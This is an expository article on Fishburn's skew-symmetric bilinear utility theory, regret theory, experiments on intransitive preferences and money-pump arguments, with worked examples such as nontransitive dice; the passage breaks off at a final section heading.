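# Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility: a theory of choice without transitivity, and its bearing on coherence arguments about AI

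## What Fishburn's theory keeps and drops from expected utility

Peter Fishburn of Bell Laboratories published skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a mathematical theory of choice under risk, in 1982. In this theory, an agent may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The question is whether an agent with such preferences can be rational, or whether every rational agent, and so any sufficiently capable AI system, must rank its options in a single order and maximize expected utility.

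Expected utility is the older theory and still the standard one. Daniel Bernoulli proposed its core idea in 1738, arguing that people should value a gamble by the average subjective value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, rather than by the average sum of money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived its modern form in 1944 from a few assumptions about preference. One of these, transitivity, forbids the cycle above. Many economists consider it the cornerstone of rational choice, as Fishburn (1991) reported in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, and others attribute apparent violations to faulty experiments or careless choices. A well-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, the subject of *Money-Pump Arguments*, in which a sequence of offers leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Fishburn disagreed, writing in the same survey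 that he had long ago "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory". Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) quote this remark in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, which applies his theory to dividing objects by lottery.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery. Any two lotteries p and r can be mixed. The mixture λp + (1−λ)r, with λ between 0 and 1, is the lottery an agent faces if it gets p with probability λ and r otherwise.

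Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) uses a version with four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, it prefers p to r. Continuity means that if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then p with a small enough chance of r mixed in is still better than q, and r with a small enough chance of p mixed in is still worse than q. This rules out prizes so good that even the slightest chance of them outweighs everything else. Independence means that if the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers λp + (1−λ)r to λq + (1−λ)r, for any lottery r and any probability λ above zero.

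An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(a)u(a).

Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, treats continuity as an axiom needed mostly so that real numbers can represent preferences. Researchers have attacked independence more often than any other axiom. Its usual defence splits the choice between two mixtures into two stages. A coin first determines whether the agent gets r. If it does, the agent gets r whichever mixture it chose, so only the other branch matters, and there the choice is between p and q. Fishburn accepts this reasoning when chance actually settles the prize in two stages. He rejects it elsewhere, because the same lottery can be divided into stages in many ways, and different divisions can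 push people towards opposite choices. On his account, the axiom looks compelling partly because of how its defenders describe the choice.

### A number for each pair

No theory that gives each lottery its own number and picks the higher one can represent a cycle, since A's number would have to be higher than itself. Fishburn's way out was to attach the number to a pair of lotteries. That move alone achieves nothing: set φ(p,q) to 1 whenever the agent prefers p to q and to 0 otherwise, and any preferences at all fit, as Fishburn points out. The content lies in the restrictions on φ:

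- The agent prefers p to q exactly when φ(p,q) > 0.
- φ(p,q) = −φ(q,p).
- φ(p,q) = Σ p(a)q(b)φ(a,b), where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes a and b.

The second line is skew-symmetry. The third follows from bilinearity (φ is linear in each of its two lotteries). It defines φ(p,q) as the average of φ(a,b) when outcome a is drawn from p and outcome b is drawn independently from q. A finite table of numbers for pairs of outcomes therefore fixes the agent's preferences over infinitely many lotteries. Becker and colleagues write the table as a matrix with zeros on the diagonal, in which each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above. With three outcomes, there are three numbers to choose.

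Fishburn warns against reading φ(a,b) too literally as how much better a is than b, since the numbers are derived from choices between lotteries and need not measure how strongly the agent feels. Regret theory, which arrives at the same formula in a different way, does give them a psychological meaning. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras had discussed this form before Fishburn, in 1961. As Fishburn acknowledges, Kreweras had also proved that an agent of this kind has a most preferred option among the mixtures of any finite set of lotteries.

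### The axioms behind the function

Fishburn's original paper, *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982), derives the representation from three axioms. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* (Nakamura, 2000) states them compactly. Continuity here means that if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Dominance (called convexity in the 1988 book) requires that if the agent prefers p to q, and finds p at least as good as r, then it prefers p to every genuine mixture of q and r. The same holds with the preferences reversed, and if the agent is indifferent between p and each of the other two, it is indifferent between p and their mixtures. This is what remains of independence. Dominance compares a fixed lottery with mixtures of others, and doesn't require a preference to carry over to a new comparison in which both sides have changed.

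The symmetry axiom applies when an agent prefers lottery p to q, q to r, and p to r, and is indifferent between q and an even mixture of p and r. Suppose the agent is also indifferent between an even mixture of p and q and a gamble that gives p with probability λ and r otherwise. The axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent between an even mixture of r and q and a gamble that gives r with the same probability λ and p otherwise. Under expected utility λ must be ¾, but SSB utility allows other values.

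*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) quotes a 1984 passage in which Fishburn was unsure whether symmetry was more a convention for setting up the scale than a testable hypothesis about how people choose. An example in his own later book suggests that it is a hypothesis about choice, since an experimenter could look for the preferences it describes. A person is indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000. The same person finds an even chance of $2,000 or nothing as good as an 80% chance of winning $2,000 with a 20% chance of losing $1,000, and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing as good as a 70% chance of losing $1,000 with a 30% chance of winning $2,000. Fishburn finds nothing unreasonable in these preferences, but they violate symmetry, which would require the 80% and the 70% to be equal.

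Brandl and Brandt derive the same function from other axioms, which they consider more intuitive. Under their continuity axiom, small enough changes to two lotteries never overturn a strict preference between them. Under their convexity axiom, the lotteries better than p are closed under mixing, and so are those worse than p, those at least as good and those at most as good. Convexity is weaker than Fishburn's dominance, but their versions of continuity and symmetry are stronger than his. Continuity and convexity can also be derived from consistent choice. Suppose an agent chooses only from sets that contain all mixtures of their members. Suppose also that whatever it picks from a set, it also picks from any smaller set that still contains it, and that whatever it picks from each of two sets, it also picks when the sets are merged and their mixtures added. Brandl and Brandt prove, without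 assuming transitivity, that given some technical conditions on how choices vary, such choices are exactly those of an agent with continuous and convex preferences. This is an argument for the theory, though it doesn't support the symmetry axiom, and it assumes that randomizing between options is always possible.

If the axioms hold, φ is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. The utility function u in expected utility is less constrained, since any constant can also be added to it. The zero point of φ is fixed because φ equals zero when the agent is indifferent between the two options.

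### Expected utility as a special case

*SSB utility theory* (1984), Fishburn's account for economists, lists continuity, convexity and monotonicity among the properties the theory keeps, and transitivity and independence as the axioms it drops. Restoring the two dropped axioms one at a time shows why they are not equally strong.

Add transitivity and the result is weighted linear utility, a theory due to the economist Chew Soo Hong. It is enough to require transitivity of indifference, as Nakamura notes, because strict preference then has to follow. The function takes the form

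φ(p,q) = u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p),

where u(p) and w(p) are the averages, under p, of a utility and a weight for each outcome. Where the weights are positive, the agent simply prefers the lottery with the higher ratio u(p)/w(p). An outcome with a large weight pulls the value of a mixture towards its own value more strongly than its probability alone would. Add independence as well and the weights become constant, which leaves φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q). That is expected utility. In this case φ adds up along a chain: φ(p,r) is always φ(p,q) plus φ(q,r).

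If independence is added first instead, the theory reduces to expected utility at once, because, as Hara and colleagues observe, an SSB agent that satisfies independence is automatically transitive. To see why, suppose the agent has a cycle, with φ(p,q) = x, φ(q,r) = y and φ(r,p) = z, all positive. Mix p and q each half-and-half with r. By bilinearity, the comparison between the two mixtures equals (x − y − z)/4. Independence requires this to be positive, so x must exceed y + z. The same step applied to q and r, each mixed with p, requires y to exceed x + z. Both inequalities cannot hold when x, y and z are positive. Within Fishburn's framework, then, anyone who defends cycles must also defend violations of independence, but someone who rejects independence may still keep transitivity.

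Fishburn's theory keeps completeness. For every pair of lotteries, φ(p,q) is positive, negative or zero, so an SSB agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Theories of incomplete preference, which Robert Aumann began in 1962, instead keep transitivity and independence but let the agent leave some pairs unranked. In one version, the agent has a set of utility functions and ranks p above q only when p has higher expected utility under all of them. The two kinds of theory differ in how an agent may respond to a small change in one option. Suppose an agent has no preference between p and r, and prefers p to q. If r is replaced by a lottery with a 99% chance of r and a 1% chance of q, dominance requires an SSB agent to prefer p to the new lottery. An agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference, much as a person torn between two careers can stay torn after one employer slightly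 lowers the salary.

Because Fishburn's theory is more general than expected utility, some useful results in applications no longer hold. If agents maximize expected utility, objects can always be assigned by a lottery that is efficient and leaves no agent envying another's chances. Becker and colleagues construct an example with three SSB agents and three objects in which no such lottery exists. One of the three agents has intransitive preferences over the objects themselves.

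### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in the early 1950s asked people to choose between p and q, and then between p′ and q′:

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| p′ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| q′ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose p, the certain $1 million, over q, but choose q′ over p′. The second pair comes from replacing an 89% chance of $1 million in both p and q with an 89% chance of nothing. Under independence, this change should not affect the preference, so anyone who prefers p to q should also prefer p′ to q′.

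SSB utility has room for the common pattern. Let φ($1M, 0) = 11, φ($5M, $1M) = 1 and φ($5M, 0) = 13. In the first choice the pairs in which both lotteries pay $1 million contribute nothing, and

φ(p,q) = 0.10 × (−1) + 0.01 × 11 = 0.01,

so the agent takes the certain million. In the second choice there are three pairs of unequal outcomes to count:

φ(q′,p′) = 0.10 × 0.11 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.89 × 13 − 0.90 × 0.11 × 11 = 0.011 + 1.157 − 1.089 = 0.079.

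The agent takes q′. Under expected utility, φ adds up along a chain, so φ($5M, 0) would be fixed at 11 + 1 = 12. The middle term then drops to 1.068, the total becomes −0.010, and the agent prefers p′, so the Allais pattern disappears. The pattern requires φ($5M, 0) to be above roughly 12.11, so a small departure from additivity is enough to produce it.

The preferences in this example contain no cycle. Weighted linear utility gives the same three numbers when nothing, $1 million and $5 million have u values of 0, 11 and 13 and w values of 1, 1 and 12/11. Fishburn shows that SSB utility and weighted linear utility always coincide over mixtures of three outcomes that an agent strictly ranks in order. The Allais choices are therefore a reason to give up independence, but not transitivity.

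### A cycle with three dice

Suppose three dice each have three equally likely faces. Die A has 2, 4 and 9; die B has 1, 6 and 8; die C has 3, 5 and 7. An agent comparing two dice prefers the one that is more likely to roll the higher number. In Fishburn's terms, φ(a,b) is 1 when a is the higher number and −1 when it is the lower.

Two dice can land in nine equally likely ways. A beats B in five of them: the 9 beats every face of B, and the 2 and the 4 each beat the 1. B beats C in five, since the 8 beats every face of C and the 6 beats the 3 and the 5. And C beats A in five, since the 5 and the 7 each beat the 2 and the 4, and the 3 beats the 2. Each die therefore beats the next with probability 5/9 and loses with probability 4/9, so

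φ(A,B) = φ(B,C) = φ(C,A) = 1/9.

The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although it never ranks a lower number above a higher one. The cycle arises only when it compares lotteries. All three dice average 5, so an agent that maximized the expected number would be indifferent among them. Independence fails too, as it must. The agent prefers A to B, but if each is mixed with C by a fair coin flip, the comparison comes to (1/9 − 1/9 − 1/9)/4 = −1/36, so the agent prefers the mixture that contains B.

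A cycle can arise with fewer than nine different numbers. Brandl and Brandt, who study likelier-to-win preferences in detail, give one with four ranked outcomes. The first lottery gives the third-best outcome for certain. The second gives the best outcome with probability 2/5 and otherwise the worst, and the third gives the second-best with probability 3/5 and otherwise the worst. The first beats the second by a probability margin of 1/5, the second beats the third by 1/25, and the third beats the first by 1/5.

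An agent of this kind may also seem strange because it treats a win by one point and a win by seven as the same, but cycles do not depend on that. Fishburn considers an employee who compares a 90% chance of a 6% raise, a 72% chance of an 8% raise and a 61% chance of a 10% raise, with no raise otherwise. Suppose φ depends on the gap between two raises and grows with it: 1.2 for a gap of two percentage points, 3 for four, 6 for six, 8 for eight and 9.8 for ten. The employee then prefers the first lottery to the second (φ is about 0.16), the second to the third (0.05) and the third to the first (0.14). The employee chooses the better chance when the raises differ by two points, but the larger raise when they differ by four. The cycle arises because φ is more than twice as large for a gap of four points as for a gap of two. If φ were 2.4 for a gap of four, the last comparison would fall to −0.19,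 so the employee would prefer the first lottery to the third and there would be no cycle.

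## Regret as a reason for preference cycles

Regret theory starts from a feeling, whereas Fishburn derived his numbers φ(a,b) from choices, and they need not measure any feeling. David Bell proposed the theory in 1982, as did the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who worked independently of Bell and Fishburn. Someone who picks one option and learns how the other would have turned out may regret having done worse or rejoice at having done better. According to the theory, people anticipate these feelings and take them into account when they choose. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* treats regret as something people care about besides money, so they may accept a lower return to avoid it.

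### From a feeling to a formula

Loomes and Sugden start from the utility C(x) that a person would get from outcome x if it simply arrived, without any choice. If the person chooses x and misses y, regret or rejoicing adds a term that depends on the gap between the two, which makes the total C(x) + R(C(x) − C(y)). The opposite choice would have given C(y) + R(C(y) − C(x)). The difference between these totals depends only on the gap C(x) − C(y), and Q is the function that turns the gap into the difference. The person prefers the first option when

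Σ p(s) · Q[C(x) − C(y)] > 0,

where the sum runs over states of the world, p(s) is the probability of state s, and x and y are what the two options pay in that state. A state settles everything the person is unsure of, such as which ticket comes out of an urn.

If Q is proportional to the gap, the formula reduces to expected utility. Regret theory usually assumes instead that Q grows more than proportionally, so doubling the gap more than doubles Q. If φ(x,y) stands for Q[C(x) − C(y)], this means that φ(x,z) is greater than φ(x,y) + φ(y,z) whenever x is better than y and y is better than z. The employee who compared pay raises had cyclic preferences for the same reason.

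When two options are statistically independent, the probability that the first gives a while the second gives b is p(a)q(b), and regret theory's formula becomes Fishburn's. The theories differ when the options are correlated, because SSB utility in its original form uses only each option's own probabilities. Loomes and Sugden compared the two theories in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987) and argued that an agent with regret-based preference cycles need not be vulnerable to a money pump.

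Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, closed this gap with a states-additive version of SSB utility. An option f now gives some lottery f(s) in each state s. The agent compares f(s) with g(s) using an SSB function φ, and then averages the results over the states:

f is preferred to g exactly when ∫ φ(f(s), g(s)) dπ(s) > 0,

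where π gives the probabilities of the states. If every option pays a certain amount in each state, this is regret theory's formula, with φ free to take other shapes. If every option gives the same lottery in all states, it is the original SSB formula.

### Two bets and a sure £4

Suppose one ticket, drawn from a hundred, settles two bets. The first pays £18 on tickets 1 to 30, and the second pays £8 on tickets 1 to 60. A third option is £4 for certain.

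| Option | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18 bet | £18 | 0 | 0 |
| £8 bet | £8 | £8 | 0 |
| Sure £4 | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Let C(x) = x^0.8, and let Q(d) = d^1.5 for positive gaps, with the sign reversed for negative ones. The utilities of £4, £8 and £18 are then about 3.03, 5.28 and 10.10. Raising the gaps to the power 1.5 gives φ(4,0) = 5.28, φ(8,4) = 3.37, φ(8,0) = 12.13, φ(18,8) = 10.58, φ(18,4) = 18.78 and φ(18,0) = 32.09. The three comparisons are:

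- £8 bet against £18 bet: 0.30 × 12.13 − 0.30 × 10.58 ≈ 0.46
- Sure £4 against £8 bet: 0.40 × 5.28 − 0.60 × 3.37 ≈ 0.09
- £18 bet against sure £4: 0.30 × 18.78 − 0.70 × 5.28 ≈ 1.94

All three are positive, so the agent prefers the £8 bet to the £18 bet, the sure £4 to the £8 bet, and the £18 bet to the sure £4.

Now settle each bet with its own draw from a separate urn. The comparisons with the sure £4 stay the same, since £4 comes whatever the draw. But the two bets can now pay out in four combinations. Both win with probability 0.18, only the £18 bet wins with probability 0.12, only the £8 bet wins with probability 0.42, and otherwise neither does. The £18 bet against the £8 bet comes to

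0.18 × 10.58 + 0.12 × 32.09 − 0.42 × 12.13 ≈ 0.66.

The agent now prefers the £18 bet to the £8 bet, so the cycle disappears. It ranks the £18 bet first, the sure £4 second and the £8 bet last.

Each bet has the same odds whether the two share a single draw or have separate draws. With a single draw, the £18 bet wins only when the £8 bet would have won too, so a win never beats the alternative by more than the difference between £18 and £8. With separate draws, the £18 bet can win when the £8 bet would have paid nothing, and Q weights this larger difference heavily. The agent cares about what it would have had instead, as well as its chances of each prize. An expected-utility maximizer with the same C would prefer the £8 bet in both cases.

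### Why transitive regret leaves only expected utility

Under the original SSB theory, an agent can be transitive and still violate independence, as weighted linear utility shows. LaValle and Fishburn (1987) report in *Decision Analysis Under States-Additive SSB Preferences* that this cannot happen in the states-additive theory, which models regret over correlated options, because transitive preferences there are also linear. Fishburn and LaValle's 1988 paper, *Transitivity is equivalent to independence for states-additive SSB utilities*, takes its title from this result.

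A rearrangement of prizes shows why. Take three equally likely states, and three options that each pay £8, £4 and nothing in a different order:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £8 | £4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | £8 | £4 |
| Z | £4 | 0 | £8 |

X beats Y by £8 in the first state and loses by £4 in each of the others. With the numbers from the two bets, the comparison is (12.13 − 3.37 − 5.28)/3 ≈ 1.16, so the agent prefers X to Y. By the same calculation, the agent prefers Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle, even though all three options give the same odds of each prize. To avoid the cycle, the comparison must be zero, so φ(8,0) must equal φ(8,4) + φ(4,0). If the same holds for every three prizes, then φ(x,y) is a difference u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, and the agent maximizes expected utility.

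This argument requires the agent to have preferences over the rearranged options. *Transitivity in the small and in the large for states-additive SSB utilities* (1989) confirms that transitive preferences must be linear when the set of options is rich enough, but can be nonlinear when it is not.

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, showed that regret-based preferences which depart from expected utility must be intransitive, even if the agent evaluates the whole distribution of regret and rejoicing by a rule much more general than averaging over states. The first step of their proof says that an agent is indifferent between options with the same odds. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, showed that the statement of this step fails because it leaves out completeness. Without completeness, an agent that never finds any option at least as good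 as any other meets the stated conditions, since it has no preferences that could conflict, but it isn't indifferent. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal restored completeness and monotonicity, which the main theorem had already assumed, and specified the kind of continuity they needed. The theorem stands, though they concede that the first step follows almost immediately from that continuity condition, and add that a weaker one is enough.

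The theorem does not cover statistically independent lotteries, where regret may work differently. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, imagine a gambler who loses at roulette after deciding against craps. The gambler is unlikely to compare the loss with each unobserved roll of the dice, and may just regret not having played craps. If regret concerns the rejected lottery as a whole, preferences can be transitive without following expected utility. This makes it harder to base Fishburn's original theory on regret, because his formula compares each outcome with every outcome of an independent lottery, and the gambler has little reason to do that.

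### Whether people have such cycles

The prizes and odds in the two-bets example come from an experiment by Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden. According to Bikhchandani and Segal's *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (2021), a significant number of participants showed the cycle calculated above.

The cycle may come from how the bets are displayed rather than from regret. In 1993 Starmer and Sugden reported that people tend to give a prize more weight when a table lists it under two events than under one event of the same total probability. A table comparing the £8 bet with the £18 bet has to show the £8 prize in two columns, while a table comparing the £8 bet with the sure £4 needs only one. This difference could make the £8 bet look better in the first comparison than in the second, and so produce the cycle even in someone who never thinks about the forgone prize.

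Later experimenters also worried about error, since a person with transitive preferences who sometimes presses the wrong button will occasionally produce a cycle. In a 2015 study, Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Alessandra Cillo measured regret theory's functions for each participant, then built choices in which the theory predicted that person would cycle. They observed few cycles and couldn't rule out that those few were random errors.

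Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, asked the same questions more than once to separate errors from preferences, since a real cycle should recur. They tested 127 students and 162 people recruited online. One set of choices involved a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50, and $37 for certain. The cycle they predicted runs in the opposite direction to the regret cycle. Only one student repeated the predicted cycle within the first session, and none did in the second, while 25 students repeated a single transitive order in the first session alone. The regret cycle was also rare, but it had little chance to appear because they described the lotteries without states, so participants had no common draw to think about.

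David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna collected stronger evidence by asking 100 participants to choose twice between each pair of gambles in 11 sets of three. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing cycles in three of the sets, in the direction he attributes to regret theory. In one set, gamble A paid 15, 15 or 3 pounds with equal chances, B paid 10 pounds for certain, and C paid 27, 5 or 5 pounds with equal chances. Twenty-six people chose B over A, C over B, and A over C both times, and nobody repeated the opposite cycle. Birnbaum's model estimates that 51% of people truly had this cyclic preference in that set, and 18% on average across all 11. The model fits that set badly, so the count of 26 is more reliable than the 51% estimate.

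Repeating a question doesn't always reveal which option a person prefers, because errors may favour one option. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, therefore also used response times. People decide faster when they favour an option more strongly, so response times help indicate how close a choice was. Given enough repetitions, times and choices together can sometimes establish which option a person prefers, whatever form the errors take. In two existing datasets, the method revealed genuine cycles in 19% and 14% of the sets of options for which it could determine all the preferences. The most common cycles resembled those of regret theory, with people repeatedly giving up a little money for a slightly better chance, then accepting a much lower chance to get the money back.

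Some people do seem to have cyclic preferences in some choices, though regret is only one possible cause. The stakes in these experiments are small, typically under $50. If people do compare options by averaging over states, the size of the stakes shouldn't matter much. Bikhchandani and Segal prove that if such an agent has one cycle, it has cycles near every option and also among options that lie far apart. In the two-bets example, multiplying all the prizes by 1,000 multiplies every comparison by the same factor, so the cycle remains. Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that real people behave like this. They find it plausible that the gap between 8 and 0 feels larger than the gaps from 8 to 4 and from 4 to 0 combined, but less plausible for 8,000, 4,000 and 0. They suspect that cycles often reflect a lack of thought, and that people think harder about large decisions.

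### Whether regret is a good reason

That suspicion matters more for the question of rationality than the number of people who cycle, because many people can make the same mistake. If cycles vanished once people had thought their choices through, they would be hard to present as considered preferences. People who saw their cycle and kept to it might still be wrong, but not through carelessness. Regret cannot justify a cycle that comes from the layout of a table.

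Loomes and Sugden argue that someone who feels regret and rejoicing cannot be called irrational for consistently taking those feelings into account. Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker regard such regret as needless self-harm, because dwelling on the other bet after the draw makes people enjoy their winnings less.

Both can be right, since it may be foolish to feel regret and still sensible to plan around it. Similarly, a person with a groundless fear of flying can reasonably take the train. This defence is weaker for someone who could easily get rid of the regret, and it doesn't apply to an agent that has preferences with the same structure but feels no regret.

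Bell's approach suggests that such preferences may not be cyclic. Bell argues that expected utility appears to fail only because money is an incomplete description of what people get. Winning nothing when the other option would have paid £8 is a different outcome from winning nothing when it would have paid £4. On this description, the £18 bet is a different option when the alternative is the £8 bet than when it is the sure £4, so the three choices do not form a cycle. But transitivity then rules out very little, because almost any cycle disappears if the description of an outcome can include what the agent turned down.

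## Whether an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited

An agent with cyclic preferences looks easy to exploit, whatever the reason for the cycle. Suppose the agent that prefers die A to die B, B to C and C to A will receive the number it rolls in pounds. It starts with A. A seller offers to swap C for A, then B for C, and the agent accepts both trades. The seller then offers A in exchange for B and a penny. Numbers on different dice differ by at least £1, so the penny doesn't change which die wins on any roll, and A less a penny still beats B by 1/9. The agent accepts. It now has its original die and a penny less, and the seller can repeat the trades.

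This standard money pump works only on an agent that considers each trade in isolation. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices, starting with the last, before choosing now. It would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A less a penny. It prefers C to that, so it would refuse the second. The first trade would therefore leave it with C, which it prefers to A, so it makes that trade, refuses the next, and pays nothing. Johan Gustafsson, the philosopher who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this defence. Losing money to someone who knows more is not necessarily a sign of irrationality, so a convincing pump has to work on an agent that knows every offer from the start.

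### Fishburn's reply

Fishburn agreed that being a money pump is irrational, but found it hard to imagine a sensible person playing the game after understanding it. He complained that the pump adds strategy and deception to a basic problem of choice. In his 1991 survey, he added that it "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world". Brandl and Brandt, who quote the remark, take the transitive thinking to be about money.

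That remark does little to protect the agent, because the agent's loss doesn't depend on transitivity. If it compares A with A less a penny, rolling each separately, A wins in six of the nine possible outcomes. φ is then 1/3, three times the margin by which each die beats the next. So by its own direct comparison, the agent has ended up with something worse than it started with.

Fishburn's better argument is that the pump shows a lack of imagination about how to choose. None of the three dice is a sensible choice, since the agent prefers another to each of them, but it can also choose among mixtures. Let m be the lottery that gives each die with probability 1/3. Then

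φ(m,A) = (0 − 1/9 + 1/9)/3 = 0,

and the same holds for B and C. Because φ is linear, it is also zero between m and any mixture of the dice. The agent prefers nothing available to m, so m is a maximal lottery. It also beats A less a penny:

φ(m, A less a penny) = (1/3 − 1/9 + 1/9)/3 = 1/9.

Kreweras's result, that every finite set of options has a maximal lottery among its mixtures, follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose two players name options x and y, and the second pays the first φ(x, y). Because φ is skew-symmetric, the game favors neither player and its value is zero. By the theorem, each player can randomize so as to lose nothing on average, whatever the other does, and the probabilities that achieve this form a maximal lottery. For a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In an example of Brandl and Brandt's,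 100 delegates vote on three budget proposals. Majorities prefer the first to the second by 40 votes, the second to the third by 10, and the third to the first by 10. The maximal mixture gives the proposals weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

The example also has a fourth proposal, which gets no weight, and withdrawing it leaves the choice unchanged, as contraction consistency requires. This is one of the two conditions in Brandl and Brandt's theorem on consistent choice. The other, expansion consistency, concerns merged sets. An SSB agent that picks maximal options meets both, so its choices can be consistent without being based on a ranking. On Brandl and Brandt's account, the money pump works by offering the options a few at a time, so the agent never faces all the mixtures together. If it did, it could pick m and would not want to exchange it later.

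### A pump that works on agents with foresight

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz changed the standard pump so that the seller repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. Refusing then no longer secures A, and backward induction leads the agent to accept every trade. But the agent has to predict that it will choose rationally even after it has made an irrational choice. Dougherty (2014) objects in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that one mistake might be enough to shake the agent's confidence.

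Dougherty's own pump does not rely on backward induction. The agent starts with a pint of each of three ice creams and has cyclic preferences between the flavours. In each of three trades, it pays to replace one pint with a pint of a flavour it prefers, so each trade is an improvement whatever happens in the other two. But after all three, the agent has the same pints and less money. The argument requires the agent's preference between any two flavours to stay the same however much ice cream it has. As Dougherty admits, the pump fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but transitive over larger amounts.

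Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solved the problem by putting the payment first. With the dice, their Upfront Money Pump works as follows. The agent owns A, and it knows that it will face up to three choices:

1. Pay a penny to keep A and end the offers, or go on.
2. Exchange A for B and end the offers, or go on.
3. Exchange A for C, or keep A.

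At the third choice, the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. At the second, it would take B, because it prefers B to C, which it would end up with if it went on. At the first, going on would leave it with B, and it prefers A minus a penny to B, so it pays the penny, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

The agent doesn't need to trust that it will choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose it could reach the third choice without having done anything irrational. It would still be rational, so it would take C. But then refusing B at the second choice was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that refusing to pay at the first choice is also a mistake.

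The seller can increase the loss beyond a penny. If the seller makes three more offers before the others (A less two pence, then B less a penny, then C less a penny), the agent pays two pence by the same reasoning. Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it could have kept for free.

### Whether a mixture helps

Fishburn's agent might try to avoid exploitation by randomizing at each choice. This doesn't help, because when the agent can choose either of two options or any mixture of them, the option it prefers is always the best choice. If it prefers C to A, for example, it also prefers C to any lottery between the two that gives A some chance. It therefore takes C outright at the third choice, takes B at the second, and pays at the first.

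It could instead plan the whole sequence, drawing a die at the start and then making whatever choices lead to that die. This plan gives it m, which it prefers to paying. But whichever die it draws, it must at some point act against its present preference:

- If it draws A, it must refuse C at the third choice, although it prefers C to A.
- If it draws B, it must refuse to pay at the first choice, although it prefers A less a penny to B.
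- If it draws C, it must refuse B at the second choice, although it prefers B to C.

The agent can reduce the conflict by randomizing as late as possible. It goes on at the first choice, takes B with probability 1/3 at the second, and tosses a coin between A and C at the third. Only the coin toss now conflicts with its preferences, since it prefers taking C outright by 1/18. But this still undoes the plan, because if the agent foresees that it will take C instead of tossing the coin, it will take B at the second choice and so pay at the first.

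Contraction consistency doesn't prevent this. At the third choice B is gone, so m is no longer available, and the condition doesn't restrict what the agent chooses instead. An agent can therefore satisfy both of Brandl and Brandt's conditions at every step and still pay.

The same conflict appears between two methods of calculation. LaValle and Fishburn find an agent's best choices by listing its complete plans in a table and applying linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under constraints. For the dice, the table has four plans, which end in A less a penny, B, C and A. The best mixture gives the last three a probability of 1/3 each, so the agent never pays the penny. The more familiar method works backwards through a decision tree, one choice at a time. LaValle and Fishburn offer it for transitive preferences, which in their theory means expected utility. With the dice,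 it leads the agent to pay. An agent with cyclic preferences can therefore have a best plan that it won't carry out when it chooses one step at a time.

Fishburn's reply works if the agent can take m as a binding option, with a machine drawing the die and nobody making further offers. If offers continue after the draw, owning m does not protect the agent. In another of Gustafsson's pumps, applied here to the dice, the agent starts with m, and the seller asks for a penny to make no further offers. If the agent refuses, the seller waits for the draw and then offers, for two pence, the die that beats the one drawn. The agent would accept this trade whichever die was drawn, so refusing to pay the penny would leave it with an equal chance of each die, less two pence. That is worse than m less a penny, so the agent pays the penny.

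Even stopping the offers before the draw may not be enough. The agent is indifferent between m and A, so it prefers A plus a penny to m. It also prefers C less two pence to A plus a penny, and m less a penny to C less two pence. Each of these comparisons comes to 1/9. These three options form a new cycle with m, and the seller can use it to build another Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays a penny to keep m. Brandl and Brandt are right that the owner of m has no wish to exchange it for another mixture of the original dice, but the owner does want to exchange it for A plus a penny. Fishburn could answer that the new options have a maximal lottery of their own. This helps only if the agent can take that lottery as a binding option too. Otherwise, the agent has to stick to a plan against its preferences.

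### Sticking to a plan

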